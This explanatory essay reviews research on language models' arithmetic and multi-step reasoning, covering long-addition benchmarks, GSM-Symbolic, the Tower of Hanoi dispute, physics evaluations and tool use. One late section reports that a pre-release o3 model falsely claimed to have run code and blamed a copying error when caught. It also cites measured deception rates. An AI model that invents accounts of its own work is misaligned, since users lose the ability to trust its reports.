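The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models are bound to fail at long outputs, because even a 1% chance of error per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that tokens aren't equally risky. Most are nearly certain once the context is clear, and a few key ones decide whether the answer is right. Their paper reviews other people's results and has no new measurements, but the objection is sound. It does little to help with addition, however, because Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key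 tokens to grow more slowly than the text, while the number of close carries in a random sum grows in proportion to its length.

### When one mistake leads to another

The assumption that errors are independent fails more seriously when a model reads its own errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

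Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per turn fell because the text grew longer or because mistakes accumulated in it. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, even though the scoring checked only whether the latest addition was right. Very large models lost little accuracy from the length of the text but still did worse when the history contained errors.

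By contrast, when Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on right answers makes a model less likely to continue the pattern in the conversation. They also point out that the software deletes earlier reasoning between turns, so each turn starts fairly fresh.

Reasoning also allowed far longer calculations in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

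GPT-5 was also among the models that made mistakes on Google's long sums, which need at most a hundred column additions. The prompts and settings differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5 can add small numbers and may have had more trouble keeping its place in two long rows of digits.

### What the written steps contribute

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested how much writing out the working helps by giving Olmo-3-7B the same sums with and without it. The sums had two, four or six digits. Olmo-3-7B is an open model whose makers have released copies from successive stages of training. The earliest copy had learned by imitating worked examples, the next had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the final one had also practised on problems with checkable answers.

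Only the final copy gained significantly from writing out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points. This is limited evidence that it benefited more than the earliest copy, because the difference between their gains wasn't significant. Dalton also left out unfinished replies, and the final copy often failed to stop on six-digit sums.

Dalton gave each of the three copies working that another had written and asked for the final answer. All three did about equally well from the same working, and all three did better when the working came from the final copy. The last stage of training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

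Dalton then prevented the model from looking back at particular lines. In the two later copies, blocking a line that applied a carry or split up a number changed what followed much more than blocking a heading or a repetition of the question. The model was therefore using its written carries and splits. The middle copy depended on its carry lines about as much as the final one did, but without a comparable gain in accuracy, since a written carry helps only if it is right.

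### Sums of a thousand digits

Newer models that can write at length do far better than the ones Google tested. Mohsenvand (2026) published a comparison in *Sketchpad* on 31 October 2026. It used 220 problems, 20 at each of 11 lengths, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The prompt asked for the exact integer in a box at the end. The commercial models ran at high reasoning effort and could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including reasoning. Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance and ran each model once.

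| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50/60 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 99/120 | 149 |
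| Qwen3.5-27B | 38/60 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 82/120 | 121 |

The three leading models got every product right, including those of two 20-digit numbers, which take 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method. They made errors only when adding two 300-digit or two 1,000-digit numbers. Multiplication is harder than addition, but the multiplication problems were much shorter to read and write. To add two 1,000-digit numbers, a model must read 2,000 digits, and the token limit leaves about 33 tokens per column for reasoning and answer together.

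Many of the errors came from running out of tokens, including nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 and most of the open models' errors. Some of these models might have scored higher with a larger budget. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are more worrying for a user, because both models finished well within the token limit and gave wrong answers that looked like any others. Those answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single carrying mistake could explain the smallest error, but the largest looks more like the result of shifting the digits or dropping a run of them.

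Written reasoning made one very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, less accurate. It got 23 problems right when it answered directly and only 3 when it reasoned first. In all 217 of its failures with reasoning, it ran out of tokens before it finished writing.

These results and Google's come from studies that differ too much for a comparison to show that reasoning has nearly solved long addition. The studies have no model in common, and the leading models in the October comparison are much newer. Google's prompt asked for just the answer, while Mohsenvand's left room for working and came with a high reasoning setting and a stated budget. Google accepted a right answer anywhere in the reply, while Mohsenvand counted only the last boxed number. The tests share only three lengths of sum, 10, 30 and 100 digits, and at each length Mohsenvand had 20 problems and Google had 100. The improvement is real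 for someone choosing a system today, but it is unknown how much of it comes from better networks and how much from more writing.

The small number of problems also limits what the October comparison can show about the leading models themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better at 1,000 digits than at 300, almost certainly by luck. A model that gets about one problem in a hundred wrong could still score 60 out of 60 on the shorter sums.

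### Thirty-two attempts in base 7

Models are trained on a great deal of decimal arithmetic but very little in other number systems. In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6 and a column carries when it reaches seven, so 5 + 6 is written 14 (one seven and four units). The method is the same as in school, but familiar number facts such as 5 + 6 = 11 no longer apply.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the two systems in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model made 32 separate attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. The base-7 prompts explained the carrying rule.

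Every model solved every decimal addition problem at least once in 32 attempts, but the models left an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems unsolved. Performance could drop abruptly as the numbers got longer. One seven-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplication problems and on 74% of four-digit ones.

Success on the first try was a poor guide to success in 32. Researchers call the share of problems solved in a single attempt pass@1, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts pass@32. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success on every problem, one would follow from the other:

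```
pass@32 = 1 − (1 − pass@1)^32
```

On three-digit base-7 addition, the smallest model had a pass@1 of 8%. The formula gives a pass@32 of 93% for that rate, and the actual figure was 98%. On six-digit base-7 products, a 14-billion-parameter model had a pass@1 of 14%, for which the formula gives a pass@32 of 99%. The actual figure was only 84%, because the model failed every attempt at eight of the 50 problems. The 14% was most likely an average over some problems the model could often solve and others it almost never could, and retrying helps only with the first group. The smallest model never solved a base-7 product of seven digits or more.

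Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Each attempt was limited to 10,240 tokens, and the models used an average of 7,391 on base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 on decimal addition. Some attempts may have reached the limit before making a mistake. Pass@32 also counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers is right, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct.

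### A small model that is exact at any length

Testing a model on samples can't prove that it will get the next long sum right. Mohsenvand mainly wanted to show that a network can be guaranteed to get it right if ordinary code strictly limits its input. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, solved all 220 problems. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same small model that solved only 23 of them alone, with some extra trained parameters.

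Sketchpad sets out each problem on a grid, like squared paper. The network never sees the whole grid. At each step it receives the name of an operation and a picture of three cells, which Mohsenvand calls a view. In addition, the cells are the incoming carry, the top digit and the bottom digit of one column. The network gives the column's total in a single forward pass. The code then writes the digit and any carry on the grid, moves one column to the left and shows the network the next view. For 4,567 + 3,432 the steps are:

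```
carry     top       bottom     network's output
blank     7         2          9
blank     6         3          9
blank     5         4          9
blank     4         3          7
blank     blank     blank      halt
```

When a network wrote this same sum from left to right, the first digit was hard to determine. Here the network starts at the right, so the carry into each column is already on the grid when the network reaches it.

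The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each of the two digit cells can be blank or hold any of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A thousand-digit sum has more columns than a short one, but no new kinds of column. Multiplication adds 1,553 views, and subtraction, division and square roots add another 651, making 2,446 in all. Mohsenvand trained the network on all of them and then checked every one.

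The main theorem explains why that check is enough. Let f be the network's output for a view, and let T be the correct output. Each step changes the grid according to the rule:

```
next grid = paint(current grid, f(view of current grid))
```

The theorem states that the network's calculation matches the correct one at every step, for inputs of any length, if and only if the network's output f(v) equals the correct output T(v) for every view v that a correct calculation can reach. Both calculations start from the same grid. If they agree after some number of steps, the network's next output is correct, so it produces the correct next grid. The two calculations therefore agree at every step. Conversely, a wrong output for one view makes any calculation that reaches that view wrong, provided different outputs leave different marks on the grid. Mohsenvand proved the theorem in Lean, software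 that checks every step of a proof.

The argument depends on each view containing everything the network reads. If the network could also read its earlier steps, as a model does in ordinary written reasoning, the same two digits could follow endlessly many different histories. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests would then be enough. For any such set, the proof constructs a network that passes every test but fails on some longer input, because a small push towards the wrong answer grows with the length of the text. Passing tests therefore can't rule out such a flaw in real reasoning models, though the proof doesn't show that they have it.

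Rounding inside a computer could also break the guarantee, because the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. Mohsenvand therefore measured how far the right token's score exceeded the next best for every view, on the laptop that would run the system. The margin was smallest for 5 + 6 with no carry. Even there, the right token would still score highest if each score changed by less than half the margin, and the variations Mohsenvand measured stayed within that limit. The check matters because compressing an earlier version of the network caused wrong answers in some cases where the margin had been comfortable.

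Sketchpad's perfect score is not directly comparable with the others, because GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, received a line of text and had to organise the calculation itself. In Sketchpad, a few hundred lines of code lay out the numbers, choose which cells the network sees, keep all the intermediate results and, in division and square roots, run the outer loop. The network does all the digit arithmetic, but much of what goes wrong in long sums comes from losing track of position, and the code keeps track of that. The network has in effect learned a table of 2,446 entries. A conventional program could store the same table and work much faster than Sketchpad, which takes about a tenth of a second per step.

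The guarantee covers the network's steps and assumes that the code around them is correct. Mohsenvand didn't prove in Lean that the layouts produce only the listed views or that the procedures compute what they should, but the code checks at every step that the view is on the list, and the procedures are standard. The guarantee also doesn't cover turning a person's question into a calculation. Mohsenvand trained a second version of the network to hold a conversation and write out the calculation a question calls for. It wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems, and Sketchpad would then carry out that calculation exactly, giving an answer to a different problem.

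## Word problems and long chains of steps

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them, both of which are given in a plain addition problem. In one example from 2024, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, wants to make $24 on the trade, and needs to find the right selling price per share. The arithmetic is easy: 24 ÷ 6 = 4, and 40 + 4 = 44. The harder part is seeing that the $24 is a profit and that it covers all six shares. Someone who misses the second point adds 24 to 40 and gets the wrong answer, 64, even though the addition is correct.

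### New questions for a familiar test

For several years the usual measure of this skill was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95%. But companies collect training text from the internet, where the questions and answers were available, so the scores might have been partly due to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

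Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind that people wrote without help from a language model. The team threw out any problem for which a second person reached a different answer, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the old test. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% they would get by guessing.

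The worst-affected models did 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. No model could have memorised answers to questions that didn't exist yet, so most of the ability was real, though contamination had inflated some scores.

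### The kiwi problem

Later in 2024 a team mostly from Apple tried a different check. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and produced 50 versions of each. They also wrote versions with extra clauses, some of which mattered to the answer and some of which didn't. One problem is about Oliver, who picks kiwis on three days:

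```
plain:          44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, twice Friday's number on Sunday
                44 + 58 + 88 = 190

new numbers:    31 on Friday, 67 on Saturday, twice Friday's number on Sunday
                31 + 67 + 62 = 160

extra clause:   as in the plain version, but five of Sunday's kiwis were small
                44 + 58 + 88 = 190
```

One word problem asks for a total number of kiwis and mentions that five of them are small. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

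The team tested 25 models. These five show the range of results, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

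Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically, but the evidence for this is uneven.

The evidence is weakest for the changed names and numbers. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that several of the reported effects weren't statistically significant. Apple's researchers treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although it depends partly on chance. A model that gets 80% of such questions right will typically score about four points above or below that on any particular set of 100. Chance also accounts for the gap of more than 12 points, which Apple stressed, between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets. The standard deviation of its scores was 3.0 points, slightly less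 than chance alone would produce.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so luck should hardly matter. Gemma 2 9B sometimes got a question right and then got it wrong when the names were changed. That is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but it doesn't show that its average accuracy fell.

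Accuracy clearly fell when the team added relevant clauses, but those clauses made the problems harder. In one question, a 60-minute phone call is priced at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that, which comes to $31. The first extra clause lowers the rate to 30 cents after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. The second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which leaves $18. A pupil would also make more mistakes on the last version. Arithmetic slips explain only part of the drop. In Gemma 2 9B's solutions to the hardest version, 97.1% of the individual calculations were right. If each solution needs six calculations, 84% of solutions (0.971⁶) would be free of slips at that rate, but the model scored 42%. Most of its failures must have come from setting up the problem wrongly.

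The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most, and a drop from 95% to 63% is too large to be chance. But school problems rarely include a useless fact, so training on them rewards a model for using every number. Some of Apple's questions are also debatable. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. A question about school supplies gave current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The correct total was $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

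Apple's own table suggests that the problem was shrinking. Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 67 points, but it lowered the score of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, by about 19. People still cited the paper as a description of language models in general. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, tests whether the frontier models of 2026 have the same problem. Its writer began the work out of frustration at these citations and at having seen no follow-up showing that newer models had improved.

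### Five hundred everyday calculations

Unlike school problems, everyday questions often leave out facts the solver needs. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five freely available chat systems in October 2025 on 500 everyday questions about topics such as loans, lottery odds and the adult weight of a puppy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7% of the errors and faulty calculation for 33.4%. Most of the rest came from a wrong formula (13.4%) or a wrong assumption (11.8%).

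An answer counted as correct only if it matched an online calculator's displayed result to the last digit. For $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly for 18 months, the correct answer was $53,892.27. DeepSeek answered $53,890.45, which was $1.82 too low, and got no credit. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but then wrote 31.8 instead of 31.9. Other errors would matter to a user. For example, ChatGPT gave the odds of matching five of six lottery balls as 1 in 401,397, when they were 1 in 520,521.

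At least one of the printed examples isn't an arithmetic error at all. A 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month and earns 7% a year, compounded annually, until the age of 67. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to Grok's value for 40,000 × 1.07³², which was about $48 too high. But the two answers are more than $46,000 apart. They differ because of when the savings start to earn interest:

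```
$6,000 paid in at the end of each year:      $1,009,919.76   (answer key)
$6,000 paid in at the start of each year:    $1,056,211.38   (Grok 4)
```

Grok's total is correct to the cent under the second assumption, and the question doesn't say which assumption to use. We can't tell from one example how many of the other errors are like this, but it is one of only seven samples the paper prints.

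Four of the paper's seven authors work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied both the questions and the answers. The paper recommends that language models hand numerical work to dedicated calculation software, which is still good advice, as the tests of long addition showed. But the headline scores measure how often the free chat systems of 2025 exactly matched one company's calculators, including on choices the questions left open.

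### Disks, boats and a collapse

A model that can easily do one calculation may still fail when it has to do hundreds in a row. In June 2025, another Apple team tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) with four puzzles that need no arithmetic and can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

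The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

```
moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1
```

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that didn't reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt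 didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

An abrupt collapse doesn't have to mean that an ability suddenly disappears. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. If each move has the same independent chance of being right, that result implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move, and the formula for long sums then gives these chances of a perfect solution:

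| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 did collapse at nine disks. But the formula doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, since a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both.

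### Three objections to Apple's test

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. It argues that the results depended more on the experiment's design than on the models' reasoning.

One objection is that the longer solutions don't fit within the models' token limits. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for about twelve disks. Fifteen disks would need more than 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites a reply in which a model cut off its list for that reason. That can't be the main reason for the failures, because a model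 that merely stopped would leave a short list of correct moves, and Apple's simulator found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached, so it never had to write a long list. It still faltered at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, often using legal moves to shift the same disks back and forth.

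Lawsen's second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat with three seats cannot get six or more pairs across, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding a solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases too, but reply that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

The retest weakens that reply. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat boat that Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-seat boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across. That isn't much harder than moving eight disks, because one pair can row each of the others over and come back, which takes 197 crossings and no planning. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, because the solver has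 to search for an order that works. Solution length therefore didn't predict difficulty well in River Crossing.

The third objection is about what kind of answer to ask for. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few attempts for firm statistics. Such a program is short:

```
hanoi(n, from, to, spare):
    if n = 0, stop
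    hanoi(n − 1, from, spare, to)
    move disk n from "from" to "to"
    hanoi(n − 1, spare, to, from)
```

These five lines produce all 32,767 moves. The result shows that the models knew the method, which is unsurprising, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. But they evidently couldn't apply it reliably themselves. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. That justifies testing models without tools, but it doesn't justify calling the failures a lack of understanding, since a student who loses track at the fortieth of 255 identical steps may still understand the method.

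### Following a plan someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiment, in which models made more mistakes after earlier ones, partly with this dispute in mind. They divide a task into planning (deciding on the steps), knowledge (the facts each step needs) and execution (carrying the steps out). Their test supplies the plan and the facts, so any mistakes are in execution. They argue that the models in Apple's study also had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong.

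Apple's own results support this for the Tower of Hanoi, where giving the models a plan didn't help, as it should have if they had lacked one. Shojaee and colleagues report the same finding as evidence of a limit on reasoning, so part of the dispute is over whether carrying out known steps counts as reasoning. The argument doesn't extend to every puzzle. In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, which is probably too early for accumulated slips to be the cause.

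If execution is the bottleneck, small improvements matter a great deal. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula for compounding errors around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, given an accuracy of p per step:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. On a test of single steps, the two models would differ by less than one percentage point. These step counts are only illustrative, because real models' accuracy isn't constant. A system that checks or votes on every step can complete much longer chains, and one has completed more than a million steps without an error.

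### A day's work for a physicist

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reported that research physics is within reach of AI systems, even though the results above suggest that its obscure problems and long calculations should make it too hard. The paper used 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert in the right field could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

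One problem asks for the Page time, a milestone in how information leaves a black hole, in a particular four-dimensional setting. A physicist would first find a 2021 paper that solves a five-dimensional version, then adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them numerically, taking special care near the points where the equations break down. A co-author of that paper needed about a day to do this with the original calculation to hand.

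Each AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) got the question and no hints. All of them could write and run code. They attempted the set once with access to the web and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49/50 | 46/50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46/50 | 46/50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34/50 | 31/50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27/50 | 25/50 |
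| GLM 5.3 | 21/50 | 26/50 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Its score initially looked lower because several of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors of their own, and GPT-6 Astra had been right in every one of these cases. Other physics tests have had similar grading problems. Experts who re-graded them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found broken evaluations and scores near the maximum.

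Unlike the rest, the one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended answer depends on a slightly loose reading of the question. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per setting, so differences of a few problems mean little. A system with a true success rate of 90% would occasionally score 49 out of 50. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team can't rule out that answers leaked to the companies.

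Weaker agents made mistakes like those in school problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 copied the five-dimensional formulas into the four-dimensional Page time problem. Even Claude Opus 5.5 once used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. These errors, like subtracting the small kiwis, come from following a familiar pattern instead of the question. GLM 5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which spoiled its later answers as a missed carry spoils a long sum. GPT-6 Astra largely avoided both kinds of mistake, even though the team had added values for irrelevant quantities to some questions to make the answers numerical.

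### Why the physics can be easier than the puzzle

The contrast is partly due to newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at eight disks doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would fail there too. But the models' age can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 physics problems and, in Mohsenvand's test of the same month, got three out of twenty 1,000-digit additions wrong, although they require only the method taught in primary school.

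The biggest difference is whether the model or a program does the repetitive work. Solving an equation numerically can take far more steps than moving eight disks, but in TheoPhysEval a program carried them out, and programs repeat steps reliably. The agent had to get a modest number of decisions right: which method applies, what to change and what to compute. In the long additions and Apple's puzzles, the model had to write out every step itself, and one mistake was enough to make the answer wrong. A model may do well at the decisions and badly at the repetition.

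The physics problems also suited models trained on a great deal of text. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means extending a known result with a known technique. Most agents did nearly as well without web access, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature, including formulas that a physicist would have to look up. The river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat has a much shorter solution, but a solver that doesn't remember it has to search for it.

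Finally, specialists had already turned each physical question into a calculation with one definite answer, and they corrected the answer key when it was wrong. The retirement question in ORCA had neither advantage. Tasks that leave more of the theory to the model are harder to mark and appear to be harder to do. *PHYRD* (2026) includes 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The remaining failures on these problems include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of the theory, and algebra slips, and a program that returns the right number may not reveal any of them.

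## Calculators and code

The AI agents in the physics tests used programs to do long calculations. Using a program takes several steps, and a model can make a mistake at each one.

### One problem, one program

*Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, discusses a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶ = 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. No model had solved the problem when Epoch AI wrote the report, although it is easy to solve with a short program.

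To use Python, a model has to write a marker that opens a tool call, followed by the code, instead of continuing its working in prose. The simplest error is not to call the tool at all. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 a compound-interest problem that a short Python loop would have solved. GPT-4 had Python available but worked through the years itself and got the wrong answer.

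For the AIME problem, a model might write this:

```
count = 0
for a in range(1, 730):
    for b in range(1, 730):
        for c in range(1, 730):
            if (a**3 + b**3 + c**3) % 2187 == 0:
                count = count + 1
print(count)
```

The loops try every triple, and `%` gives the remainder after division. The program itself may be wrong. In Python, `range(1, 730)` stops at 729. If a model writes `range(1, 729)` instead, the program never tries 729 and prints 873,422 instead of 885,735. Python does the arithmetic correctly in both cases and gives no warning. A model can also leave out the last line. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that the small model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did this on another AIME problem, so its code ran but returned no output.

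The scaffold passes the code to the interpreter (the software that runs it), which must test 387,420,489 triples. That could take several minutes, and a scaffold with a shorter time limit would stop the program and return an error message. A better program first counts how many of the 729 numbers have cubes with each remainder. For each a and b, it then looks up how many values of c complete the sum, which takes at most 531,441 look-ups.

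The output returns to the model as text, 885735. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so the exam asks for only the last three digits, and a model that reports 885 instead of 735 has misread a correct result. Wolfram Alpha, an online calculation service, once gave GPT-4 a probability as an exact fraction with 1,521 digits in the numerator. GPT-4 couldn't estimate the value and didn't request it in decimal form. A model can also miscopy the number into its reply, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did in Google's addition tests.

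### Code that never ran

A model can also skip the whole sequence and claim to have done it. In April 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python, and in some conversations it claimed to have done so on its own laptop. In one case it gave a number and claimed that a program had shown it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

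A model writes both claims of running code and real tool calls as text, but only with a real tool call does the scaffold send code to an interpreter. Transluce suggested several reasons for the false claims of running code. Training that rewards only right answers does not discourage a model from giving a false account of how it got them, and a model that practised with Python may keep mentioning it when Python is unavailable. The software also deleted o3's hidden reasoning between turns, so o3 could not refer to it when a user asked how it had found an answer.

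Newer measurements suggest that the problem has shrunk, though none counts invented code runs separately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports deception of any kind in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, in conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This test is closer to an invented code run, because in both cases the model cites evidence it never had.

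OpenAI's open gpt-oss models make the opposite mistake and send real calls to tools that don't exist. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b called a particular file-editing tool whenever it edited a file, whether or not it had that tool. When the researchers asked the model to list its file-browsing tools, it gave more than 170 names, most of them made up. The scaffold's log, if the user can see it, is therefore a much better check than asking a model which tools it has or which it used.

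### From worked examples to built-in Python

The method goes back to late 2022, when Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, showed a model a few word problems whose solutions were short programs. The model then answered new problems in the same form, and Python ran the programs. For the earlier problem about Oliver's kiwis, the program would look like this:

```
friday = 44
saturday = 58
sunday = 2 * friday
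print(friday + saturday + sunday)
```

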